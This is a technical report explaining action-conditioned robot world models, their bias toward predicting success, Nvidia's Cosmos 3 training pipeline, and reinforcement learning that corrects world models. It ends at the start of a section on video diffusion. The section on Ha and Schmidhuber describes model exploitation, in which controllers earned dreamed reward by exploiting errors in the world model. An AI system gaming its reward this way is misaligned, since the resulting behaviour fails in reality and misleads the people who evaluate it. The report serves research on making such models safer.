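# Physically grounded world models trained with reinforcement learning: what they are and how their safety could be assessed

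## What a world model is and how it differs from a video generator

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to the actions of an agent, such as a robot arm, a car or a character in a video game. A robot's world model takes what the robot's cameras have recorded so far and a movement the robot could make next, and predicts what the cameras would record afterwards. It often also predicts whether the movement would bring the robot closer to finishing its task. Engineers want these predictions because real trials are slow, wear out hardware and sometimes hurt people, while a predicted trial takes only computing time.

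Since 2025, developers have turned large video generators into world models for robots and vehicles, so the two are easy to confuse. A video generator produces likely-looking video from text, images or earlier frames, and it can do this very well without representing what the agent does. The difference matters for safety because robots act on the predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. The model loses the obstacle's location and predicts a clear path, the planning software picks that path, and a small delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

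### Policies, rewards and rollouts

A policy is the rule or network that chooses an agent's actions based on what the agent observes. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the apple in the bowl") and outputs movements. These are typically a short list of numbers for how far to shift and turn the hand and how wide to open the gripper.

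Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely. For the apple, the reward could be 1 if it ends up in the bowl and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to demonstrate the right movement, but the method needs a great many attempts. A rollout is one recorded or predicted attempt, represented as a sequence of states or video frames. It can come from a real robot or from a world model, and much of the interest in world models comes from the hope that their rollouts can replace most of those from real robots.

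### The functional definition

Wang and colleagues define a world model by what it does, whatever kind of network sits inside it. It first condenses everything the agent has observed and done into an internal state:

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

It then predicts what a given action would lead to:

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1},\, z_{t+1},\, c_t,\, r_t,\, d_t \mid a_t,\, z_t)$$

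The symbols mean the following:

- $h_t$ is the history at time $t$: all observations $o$ up to now and all actions $a$ before now.
- $e_\theta$ is the encoder, the part of the network that turns this history into the internal state $z_t$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts.
- $a_t$ is the action under consideration.
- $z_{t+1}$ and $o_{t+1}$ are the next internal state and the next observation, for example the next camera frame.
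- $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the safety cost.
- $d_t$ marks events, such as the end of the attempt or a broken constraint.
- $p_\theta(\ldots \mid \ldots)$ is a probability distribution: how likely each outcome is, given the internal state and the action.

Reward and safety cost are separate because the same behavior can earn a reward and incur a safety cost. For example, a robot might drop the apple into the bowl but sweep a glass off the table on the way. To predict further ahead, the model takes its own $z_{t+1}$ and the next action as inputs, and repeats. Real systems often omit some of the outputs. Some predict rewards and internal states without generating images, and some give a single prediction instead of a distribution.

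The internal state summarizes the past and can omit details. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same reward prediction but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For example, if a hand went behind the cereal box two seconds ago, the apple is no harder to reach, but the robot still needs to remember the hand.

A video generator, by contrast, takes earlier frames and sometimes a caption as input, but no action $a_t$. A caption such as "the robot picks up the apple" does not replace the action, because it already states the result. An action-conditioned model takes a sequence of low-level actions, such as arm movements, and has to predict the result.

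*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts at least six different objects called world models, including action-conditioned environment models, plain predictors of future video, and engines for making synthetic training data. It distinguishes a broad meaning, which covers any model that predicts or generates future states of the world, from a narrow one, which requires the model to support reasoning about what different actions would lead to. Both meanings are legitimate, but the paper documents researchers collecting evidence suited to the broad one, such as good-looking video, and then discussing it as if it settled questions about the narrow one. From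 here on, this report uses "world model" in the narrow sense.

### What usually follows, and what follows from a chosen action

A hypothetical example shows why the narrow reading is harder to satisfy. A robot has to pick up an apple. Its training data contain 1,000 recordings in which the gripper closes near an apple, and in 950 of them the apple comes up with the gripper. In a new trial, the arm starts above the table, as in every recording, and the commands move the gripper to a point two centimetres beside the apple, close it and raise the arm.

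Suppose a robot's commands would raise its gripper without the apple. A video generator that ignores the exact commands still shows the gripper closing on the apple and lifting it, because that usually follows a similar opening frame. A correct world model shows the empty gripper rising and the apple still on the table. The generator is wrong every time on this command, but its average score doesn't show this because it is right 95% of the time on recordings like those in the training data.

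Yu and colleagues write the distinction as two probabilities. The generator estimates

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t),$$

the distribution of the next $H$ observations given the history. Someone choosing an action needs

$$P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t,\ do(a_{t:t+H-1})),$$

where $do(\cdot)$ means that somebody sets the actions from outside, whatever the people or programs that produced the data would have done. This is interventional prediction.

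Feeding actions into the network during training does not guarantee that it learns their effects. *Do-JEPA* (2026) explains that planning requires predicting what would happen under one action instead of another, while training on logs only rewards predicting what happened next. Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which logs are also enough to predict the outcomes of alternative actions.

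The first condition is that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose human operators squeezed harder whenever the apple was wet, and the camera cannot see wetness. Hard squeezes will then coincide with slips in the logs, and a model trained on them will predict that squeezing a dry apple hard makes it slip. The second condition is that the recordings cover the actions whose outcomes the model has to predict. If no recording contains a gripper closing two centimetres to the side, the data don't show what happens there. Both conditions can hold in a well-instrumented laboratory that records every action and the policy's inputs. They usually fail when the training data are videos of people, because nobody recorded the actions. A second network has to infer them from the video, and its errors affect every prediction.

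Interventional prediction also differs from counterfactual prediction in the strict sense, though many papers call both "counterfactual". *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) applies this distinction to driving. Suppose a car brakes behind a parked van and a cyclist then rolls out. An interventional prediction, made before the car brakes, estimates what would happen without braking by averaging over all the situations that fit what the car has seen, with and without a cyclist. A counterfactual prediction, made afterwards, estimates what would have happened without braking in that episode, so it uses the knowledge that there was a cyclist. The answers differ even though the history before braking is the same. Choosing an action in advance requires the interventional answer, while reconstructing an accident requires the counterfactual one.

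Real models do make the apple mistake. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, trace it to the habit of filling robot datasets with successful demonstrations and filtering the failures out. Their hypothesis is that a trained model behaves as if it multiplied two factors:

$$p(\hat v \mid o_0, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o_0)\cdot p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o_0, a)$$

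Here $\hat v$ is the predicted video, $o_0$ the opening frame and $a$ the action sequence. The prior depends on the scene alone, and only the residual depends on the action. In the apple example, the prior favours a lift by 95 to 5. Even if the residual favours an empty gripper by 10 to 1, multiplying the two only lowers the probability of a lift from 95% to about 66%.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested released models for this directly. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions partway through (for example, by weakening the grip or releasing too early), executed the altered versions to see which failed, and compared the models' predictions with those outcomes. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave 79% of the 484 verified failures a value above 0.5, the threshold for predicted success, and its scores separated successes from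 failures no better than chance.

In a cup-moving task on a physical arm, the model did respond to the action, but too weakly to predict most failures. In 13 of 15 failing attempts, the predicted final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, yet in 80% of the pairs the model still rated the successful action as more success-like than the failing one. Xu and colleagues explain more generally that when the data show only one action per situation, a model can fit every outcome without learning what any other action would have done. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) finds that models that predict a compressed summary of the future instead of pixels have a related problem, because under a common training method they can match their target without using the action input at all.

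*WMPO* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. In a task where a robot must slide a square onto a stick, its world model correctly predicted that a misaligned square would not go on. It missed a case in which the square got stuck at the last moment, but *WMPO* reports that such misses were rare on the validation set. The world model had also trained on the policy's own attempts, which presumably included plenty of failures, and I expect this explains much of the difference. The apple mistake looks more like a product of the data and the training method than a fixed property of world models.

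### Three senses of "physically grounded"

"Physically grounded" can refer to at least three properties of a world model, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

Some mean that the video looks physically right: objects keep their shape, fall when nothing holds them and do not pass through each other. A viewer can judge this from the video alone. The false apple lift passes this test because an apple rising in a closed gripper breaks no law of physics, even though the commands would not have produced that lift.

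Others mean that the model is tied to real actions and outcomes. Its inputs are the control signals that drive a real machine, and someone has compared its predictions with what the machine did. The false lift fails this test when someone runs the commands on the robot.

Still others mean that the model represents physical quantities such as position, shape, mass or force, rather than only pixels or an opaque internal code. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites Marble, a World Labs system that outputs three-dimensional scenes together with collision surfaces that a physics engine can use. Explicit geometry makes some checks much easier, such as whether an arm's path crosses a table edge. It does not guarantee correct predictions, since a model could store the apple's position to the millimetre and still predict that it goes up.

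From here on, we use "physically grounded" in the middle sense, meaning tied to real control signals and checked against real physical outcomes. This property bears on whether a robot can safely act on a model's predictions. A realistic appearance and explicit quantities may help a model become physically grounded, but neither can replace checking its predictions against real outcomes.

### Simulators, digital twins and policies

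Roboticists could predict motion long before world models existed. In a hand-built physics simulator, engineers write down the shapes, masses, friction and contact rules, and the program computes what follows. Such a simulator gets the apple right with almost no extra work, because its contact rules don't let a hand lift something it isn't touching. But somebody has to model every object, and soft, wet or tangled things are hard to model. For Wang and colleagues, the difference that matters for safety is in the assumptions. Engineers can state the conditions under which a physics simulator's equations hold, whereas a learned model depends on what its data covered and how well it generalises beyond them. The categories overlap, since a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of decisions is also a world model.

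A digital twin is a digital copy of one particular machine or process, such as a production line, kept up to date with sensor data from the original. A world model is usually meant to learn patterns that apply across different robots or kitchens.

A policy takes in a situation and outputs an action, while a world model takes in a situation and an action and predicts the consequences. One network can do both, as Nvidia's Cosmos 3 does, but distinguishing the two functions still helps when something goes wrong. A robot that hits a glass may have predicted the collision badly, or predicted it well but had no penalty for it, and each problem needs a different fix.

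### From Ha and Schmidhuber to Genie

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and use them to try out actions. Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined learning a model, planning with it and acting in one loop. Around the same time, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed modeling an agent's environment with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step.

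The current use of the term goes back to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which described an agent with three parts. A vision part compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. A memory part predicted the next list from the current list $z_t$, the action $a_t$ and its own memory $h_t$, written $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. A very small controller picked the actions. In one experiment, the player had to dodge fireballs. The memory part learned from 10,000 rollouts of random play and also predicted whether the player would die, so it could replace the game during training. Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary search to train the controller entirely inside this "dream". In the real game, the controller then survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task.

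In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the dreamed monsters from ever firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. This problem, which has persisted in the field since, is called model exploitation. A policy or planner gains predicted reward from errors in the world model, with no matching gain in reality. A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness the dream contained. Choosing a controller by its dream score alone would have selected the worst one, which was trained at a low temperature and scored 2,086 steps in the dream but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of random play. At the best temperature, the dream was harder than the game, and the controller scored 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the game.

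The Dreamer series, led by Danijar Hafner, kept the compact internal state but replaced evolutionary search with reinforcement learning on predicted rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its agents still played the game while they learned. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), instead learned from a fixed set of recordings and practised only inside its world model. It then collected diamonds in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

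One design choice in Dreamer 4 bears directly on interventional prediction. The same network predicts the future and chooses the actions, and it receives a label for the current task. Hafner and colleagues designed it so that the task label can affect the predictions only through the actions. Without this restriction, the network could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, which is the same mistake as in the apple example.

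Video generators improved enough that researchers began to treat them as environments. Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned controllable game worlds from internet video without records of the players' inputs. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that controllable video models such as Genie 3 were still poor at simulating the precise physics of object interactions, which limited their use for training agents. On 27 October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with real-time interaction, sound and better physics.

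Google DeepMind's product page *Genie 4* describes early robotics experiments in which a Gemini model writes a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie as text captions while the simulation runs. According to the page, details and objects can drift over time, and a session lasts about a minute. Genie 4 responds to its user, so it is more than a video generator. But a caption cannot specify a movement of two centimetres to the left as precisely as a motor command can, so for robots the captioned version falls short of an action-conditioned world model. Other developers start from the same kind of network and add real control signals. Such a model is called a world foundation model when it is large, pretrained on broad data and adaptable to many robots, vehicles or tasks.

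### Three uses, and two places for reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a world model's predictions reach a decision. The apple mistake does different damage in each.

In planning, the robot uses the model while the robot is operating. Software proposes several action sequences, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model predicts a successful lift whenever the gripper closes, the planner can't distinguish an accurate grasp from a sloppy one.

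In imagined training, a policy learns by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the world model instead of in the real environment. The robot may never use the model after training, but the policy keeps the behavior it learned from it. *GroundedDream* (2026) gives an example similar to the apple one. If the model shows the object rising after a missed grasp, the policy may start carrying it to its destination because the grasp appears to have worked.

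The remaining use of a world model is to test finished policies. The policy acts in the world model instead of the real environment, and engineers count successes and accidents before risking any hardware. The test has to run in closed loop, with the policy reacting to each new predicted observation, because replaying a fixed list of actions (open loop) would not show how the policy handles its own mistakes. *DreamTest* (2026) notes that testing, unlike training, requires the model to generate an episode from a chosen starting configuration and assess whether the agent would fail in it. A model biased towards success is badly suited to this, because its errors will make policies look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues add that such a test has little value unless the model is sufficiently independent of the policy being tested.

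Reinforcement learning can correct the world model or train a policy inside it. When it corrects the world model, the reward measures how good the model's predictions are, for instance whether an object stays in the gripper in the generated video when it did so in the recording. When it trains a policy, the world model supplies the experience, and the reward measures success at the task, such as getting an apple into a bowl. *GroundedDream* first corrects the world model, then freezes it and trains a policy inside it, so the policy can exploit any errors that the correction missed.

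## How a physically grounded world model is built

Developers build a physically grounded world model mostly by training a network to reproduce recordings. Any reinforcement learning comes at the end. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 is a useful example because its technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes each stage in detail and other groups have already built on the model. Nvidia's *LLM Info* page dates the release to 31 May 2026 and lists three sizes: Edge with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Nano with 16 billion and Super with 64 billion.

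Each model has two halves. The "reasoner" takes in text and images and answers in text, like an ordinary vision-language model. The "generator" produces images, video, sound and actions. Nvidia trained the reasoner first, copied its weights into the generator as a starting point, and then kept the reasoner fixed while it trained the generator. The generator uses the reasoner's processing of the instruction, but the reasoner receives nothing from the generator. Only the generator predicts what happens next, so it is the relevant half here.

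### From pixels to tokens

A video contains far too many pixels for a network to process one by one, so Cosmos 3 first runs it through a compressor, which Nvidia took unchanged from the open video model Wan 2.2. The compressor turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels, over four frames, into one token, a list of numbers that describes the block. The first frame gets its own tokens. A 189-frame clip (about eight seconds) at 832 by 480 pixels has about 75 million pixels and becomes 48 time steps of 26 by 15 tokens, or 18,720 tokens in total. During training, the generator handled sequences of up to 74,000 tokens.

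If the camera's view is a metre wide at the table, one such block is nearly four centimetres across, so if a gripper is about to miss an apple by two centimetres, that gap fits inside a single token. The token holds many numbers, so it can still encode the gap, but the details that decide whether a grasp works are a tiny share of what the network has to reproduce.

### Removing noise from future frames

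The generator learns by repairing damaged recordings. The training software takes the clean tokens $x_0$ of a recorded clip, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two:

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $\sigma$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the noise level and some context $c$, such as a caption. It then predicts the difference between the noise and the clean tokens, and training lowers its squared error:

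$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \right\|^2$$

Suppose one number in a token is 2 in the recording, the noise value is −1 and the noise level is 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting half of −3 from 0.5 gives back the original 2. To generate a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in several small steps until $\sigma$ reaches 0. Known frames stay clean throughout and don't count toward the training error. Given one clean opening frame, the network continues the video from it.

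Nvidia pretrained the generator in this way on 767 million images and 348 million video clips, filtered from 7.8 billion raw images and 3 billion raw videos. It trained Nano on 31 trillion tokens with 1,024 GPUs, and Super on 18 trillion tokens with 2,048 GPUs. This stage used no action data, so the result was still a video generator.

### Adding actions

Action data were introduced during "mid-training", a shorter stage of 2.4 trillion tokens for Nano and 1.9 trillion for Super. They made up 25% of the training mix. Images and silent video made up 42%, video with sound 8%, and the remaining 25% was for tasks such as turning a depth map or a road map into realistic video. If these percentages are shares of tokens, action data account for about 0.6 trillion of the 33 trillion tokens in Nano's generator training, or roughly 2%.

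The action data cover 61,300 hours, but only 8.7% of that comes from robots. Two thirds are first-person recordings of people working with their hands, 16.3% are driving logs, and 7.5% are camera movements that other networks estimated from ordinary video. To combine them, Nvidia converts every movement into a common geometric form. If $T_t$ is the position and orientation of a robot's hand at time $t$, the action is the change since the previous step:

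$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\, T_t$$

An action for a one-armed robot has ten numbers: three for the change in position, six for the rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. An action for a car has nine, and one for a person's head and hands has 57. Each type of body has its own small input and output layers, but all of them share the main network. According to an Nvidia developer guide, a robot with a different body needs its own settings for the action format, camera layout and scaling.

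These numbers describe how the hand moved, which can differ from what the controller commanded. *Cosmos 3* calls them "pseudo-actions". If a robot pulls at a jammed drawer, its hand barely moves, so the recorded action already shows that the drawer is stuck. Someone predicting the result before the robot pulls doesn't have that information. The format also has no entry for force, even though a hand resting on an egg and a hand about to crush it can be in almost the same position.

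Nvidia kept failed robot attempts in the mid-training data so that the model would also learn what happens when actions go wrong. This should reduce the model's bias towards predicting success.

### Three action modes

Nvidia gets three training tasks out of each recording by changing which tokens it covers with noise.

| Mode | Clean input | What the network generates |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Opening frames and actions | Future video |
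| Inverse dynamics | The whole video | The actions behind it |
| Policy | Opening frames and instruction | Actions and future video together |

Forward dynamics, which is the world model in the narrow sense, predicts the video that follows from an action. When the recordings contain different movements from similar opening frames, the network can only reproduce each outcome by using the action tokens. Inverse dynamics recovers the action from the video, so the network has to pick out the changes that the movement caused and disregard others, such as a flickering lamp. In policy mode, the network generates both the actions and the video, and the two have to match. All three tasks penalise a network that fails to link actions to their effects.

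However, the easiest consequence to learn is the movement of the arm, which is visible in most frames. A network could do well in all three modes by learning precisely how actions move the arm but only roughly how the arm moves the apple.

Nvidia tested whether the modes help each other on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. It trained three copies of Edge for 2,000 steps each, one per mode, and a fourth copy for 6,000 steps on all three modes. The joint model's error in recovering actions was 72% lower than that of the copy trained only on that mode. As a policy, it covered 77.3% of the target, compared with 74.1% for the policy-only copy. But its video predictions were slightly less similar to the real frames, at 26.2 decibels instead of 27.1, which corresponds to about 23% more squared pixel error.

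The evidence for mid-training as a whole is stronger. Nvidia took models with and without mid-training, fine-tuned them on DROID, a public dataset of recordings from real robot arms, and had them predict the next 16 frames from the actions. Mid-training raised the similarity between predicted and recorded frames from 23.2 to 25.5 decibels for Nano and from 22.7 to 26.0 for Super, cutting Super's squared error by more than half. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the mid-training data already included DROID recordings.

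### Simulated scenes and a robot policy

Nvidia also added simulated video of things that cameras rarely record. Five datasets cover physical interactions (collisions, cloth, liquids), robots, unusual traffic, digital humans, and warehouses (fires, forklifts narrowly missing people). To measure their effect, Nvidia fine-tuned the pretrained Nano on each dataset separately and on all five together, then scored the videos that the resulting models generated from text prompts.

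The effects were small. All five datasets together raised the overall score from 79.67 to 79.77. The physical-interaction set raised the physics score from 94.58 to 94.72, but it lowered the driving score by 1.42 points and the overall score by 0.05. Even the simulated traffic dataset lowered the driving score, by 0.38, and every dataset lowered the score for videos of people. The experiment did not involve actions, so it cannot show whether simulated scenes improve predictions of the effects of a robot's movements.

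To build the policy, Nvidia adapted Nano to DROID's 350 hours of recordings, which contain 76,000 attempts in 564 scenes. The resulting model takes three camera views, the current joint positions and an instruction. It generates the next 32 joint positions, about two seconds of movement, along with a video of the predicted result. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the model succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with detailed instructions and 20.6% with vague ones. A version adapted without mid-training succeeded in 30.2% and 16.7%, respectively.

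Nvidia compared the policy's video forecasts with what happened when a simulator executed the same actions. The match was 23.2 decibels for a fixed camera and 17.3 for the wrist camera, where the model must generate whatever comes into view as the hand moves. When the policy runs on a robot, the software saves time by not converting the forecast into images, so an operator cannot view it. Nvidia also removed failed demonstrations from the DROID data for this step. This suits a policy, which should copy good behaviour, but it may bias the accompanying forecasts back towards success.

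### Where reinforcement learning comes in

All the post-training in *Cosmos 3* is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, selected sets of examples, with recorded or curated targets and no reward. After fine-tuning on DROID, Cosmos 3 takes a real machine's movements as input, and Nvidia has compared its predictions with what that machine's cameras recorded. A model can therefore be physically grounded without reinforcement learning.

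Its predecessor, Cosmos-Predict2.5, did use reinforcement learning. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (Ali, Fidler and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods behind that model's results, along with domain-specific post-training.

A later release from November, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), turns Cosmos models into simulators that respond to actions as they arrive. It summarizes its post-training as causal learning, few-step distillation and stateful streaming, and does not include reinforcement learning in that list. Causal learning is needed because every token in a clip can draw on every other in the original generator, so a predicted frame can depend on later actions. This is acceptable for replaying a fixed list of actions, but a policy running in closed loop has not yet chosen its later actions, so each frame must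 depend only on the past. Distillation reduces the number of noise-removal steps, which makes the simulator fast enough to react.

### A hundred times more video

In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data would fix a model that predicts arms better than objects. *GroundedDream* cites their result as a reason for correcting world models after pretraining. They trained Cosmos 3 models on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects, with the positions of hands and arms as the actions. They then tested the models on 150 clips with different people, places and recording equipment. Each model predicted the next 16 frames (1.6 seconds) from one frame and the actions.

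Dong and colleagues then traced the outlines of the hands and the handled objects in the predicted and real videos and measured how far they overlapped, from 0 to 1. Tracing is imperfect, so even a perfect prediction would score only about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects. To estimate where more data would lead, they fitted a curve to the scores,

$$S(D) = S_\infty - c\,D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of hours, $S_\infty$ is the score that the curve approaches with unlimited data, and $c$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly it gets there. For hands, the limit was 0.81. Object scores were much lower and had not levelled off enough to give a limit.

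Misplaced hands also cause misplaced objects, so Dong and colleagues next worked on the hands. They drew the person's hand and arm bones as a stick figure in the camera's view, with more distant bones darker, and gave the model this drawing as an extra input. With 300 hours of video, the model then reached the hand accuracy that had previously required about 15,000 hours. Hand accuracy was now close to its limit at every amount of data, so the remaining object errors had to come mostly from something else. The object score rose by only 0.09 across the hundredfold increase in data, to 0.527, and its limit was 0.565.

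Larger models did not close the gap between objects and hands either. Super has four times as many parameters as Nano, and its object limit was 0.034 higher. At that rate, the object limit would catch up with the hand limit after about six more quadruplings, which would take about 4,000 times as many parameters as Super has.

Dong and colleagues improved the results a little by changing the training. They added extra noise around the moving objects, so that the network could not reduce its error there by copying the surrounding appearance, and they gave those regions more weight. Together, these changes raised the object score at 30,000 hours to 0.546. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when they put the extra noise in random places instead.

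*GroundedDream* takes the study as evidence that the bottleneck is how models are trained. Dong and colleagues do argue this, but they also name causes that no training method can remove. A single frame does not reveal an object's mass, friction or stiffness, and the hand covers the point of contact when it matters. If a box could either slide or tip and the model generates the wrong outcome, it scores badly even if it estimated the odds correctly. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from missing information. To handle that part, a robot would have to measure the missing quantities or prepare for several outcomes.

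The fitted limits are also uncertain because the models with less data trained for fewer steps. Dong and colleagues expect that training those models for longer would have lowered the limits further. Results also depend on how difficult the objects are. In a simulated humanoid benchmark with large, rigid objects, object scores were between 0.70 and 0.79.

### Other ways of grounding

GE-Sim 2.0, a robot world model, takes a similar drawing as its action input. Software computes where the arm will be in each frame and renders its pose as an image for the video network. *Most of the Way There* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with others and finds that such drawings make actions easy for a model to follow, but that developers have to calibrate every camera and render every frame. Building GE-Sim 2.0 also involves retraining the whole video network, adding a memory and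 a separate module for the robot's state, and training in three stages. The drawing shows where the arm is, but not how hard it grips or what lies behind it. If someone bumps the camera after calibration, the drawing will be in the wrong place.

Wang, Chen and colleagues wanted to find out how little adaptation is enough. Their system, Dianjing, starts from MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters, and freezes all of them. They added about 114 million new parameters, 0.34% of the model, and trained these on about 65 hours of video from two kinds of robot. That is roughly a thousandth of the action data in Cosmos 3. An action consists of 30 numbers for two arms, including both absolute positions and changes since the last step. In layer $\ell$ of the network, a new matrix $W_\ell$ turns the action $a_t$ into an adjustment of the settings $m_\ell(\sigma)$ through which the layer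 already adapts to the noise level:

$$\tilde m_{\ell,t} = m_\ell(\sigma) + W_\ell\, a_t$$

The matrix starts at zero, so at first the action has no effect and the generator behaves as before. Wang, Chen and colleagues, unlike Nvidia, use the commands sent to the robot, because measured movements would leak information about the outcome. If a drawer were jammed, for example, Dianjing would have to predict that the hand stays where it is.

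The most effective choice was to put more than half of the training weight on noise levels of 0.9 and above, which raised the validation score by about 7 points. At high noise levels a video network determines layout and motion, while at low levels it mostly fills in texture. Dong and colleagues also got better predictions by training on noisier input, though only around the objects. More elaborate ways of feeding in the actions added little. Dianjing did well in comparisons with real robot executions, but its long predictions are still not reliably consistent. Building it also takes few resources only for those who already have a very large video generator, and 65 hours with two robots can include only a limited range of contact.

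V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 predict abstract features instead of pixels. An encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for missing or future parts. The pretrained encoder doesn't take actions as input, so a robot also needs a predictor that does. The argument for this approach, which Dong and colleagues trace to Yann LeCun, is that training on pixel errors rewards a network for predicting whatever fills most of the picture. That is usually the background, while the contact that decides the outcome covers very little of the picture. A feature predictor can leave out details that nobody could predict.

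*GroundedDream* offers some support for this. With continued ordinary pixel-level training, the model's pixel error kept falling slowly, but it soon stopped getting better at ranking successful action sequences above failed ones. Its rollouts also barely got closer to the recordings when compared using V-JEPA 2's features.

The drawback of feature predictors is that they usually produce no images, so a policy that needs camera images cannot practise inside one directly, and a person cannot watch the prediction. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that compact internal representations in general make planning efficient but hide the structure that determines whether a prediction is physically plausible. The features that these models predict also contain no information about forces or covered objects unless the video gave some clue to them. Whether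 feature prediction captures interactions better than pixel prediction remains open, because the outline test of Dong and colleagues works only on images.

Engineers can also start from a scan of a real scene. They reconstruct its surfaces in 3D from photographs or depth measurements and load them into a physics engine, whose contact rules exclude the false apple lift. This represents shape and position explicitly, but a scan records only surfaces, so it does not show what is inside a closed cupboard, whether a mug is full, or how slippery the table is. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that models built on geometry are limited by the quality of the sensing and reconstruction behind them, and that contact, friction and material properties are hard to identify from vision alone. Engineers have to measure or guess these properties, and the simulation may still be inaccurate afterwards. Dong and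 colleagues cite work in which simulated contact and cloth stayed inaccurate after engineers had fitted the contact parameters to real data.

Dong and colleagues suggest using simulators to teach learned models about contacts and forces, which simulators compute but cameras don't record. Nvidia's simulated robot clips for *Cosmos 3* can come with object positions and contact labels, but the training objective covers only images, video, sound and actions.

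## Reinforcement learning that corrects the world model

Pretraining gives every part of the picture equal weight, so the small area where a gripper touches an object hardly affects the error. If the fingertips and the edge of an apple fill two of the 390 tokens in one time step of a Cosmos 3 clip, they get about half a percent of the weight in that step's error.

The loss also scores each short chunk of video separately, but *GroundedDream* points out that the evidence about a grasp often comes in a later chunk. The fingers hide the contact when the gripper closes, and only the lift shows whether the object was secure. A further problem is that pretraining starts each chunk from recorded frames, whereas a model in use has to continue from its own imperfect predictions.

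*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found a cruder failure, in which the model copied instead of predicting changes. About 20% of the tokens in each frame of the robot videos matched the previous frame, so the model could easily lower its error by copying. The pretrained model's multi-step predictions had a repetition rate of 48.6%.

Reinforcement learning lets developers score the finished video for whatever they care about, such as correct contact, motion or responses to actions.

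### Scoring several futures

The training software gives the model one starting view and one action sequence, and the model generates several futures. A reward function scores each one. The software then adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring futures more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with another starting view.

Wu and colleagues do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. It compares each reward $R_i$ with the other rewards in its group of $G$ futures:

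$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is called the advantage. Suppose four futures score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first future more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which gives 1.22 and −1.22.)

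The advantages depend only on how scores differ within a group. Scores of 0.19, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.11 give the same advantages, so the method reinforces the best of four bad futures as strongly as the best of four decent ones. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

The update then maximises, in slightly simplified form,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

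Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of future $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a good future more than 20% more likely brings no further gain. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, usually the pretrained model.

### A variant for video diffusion

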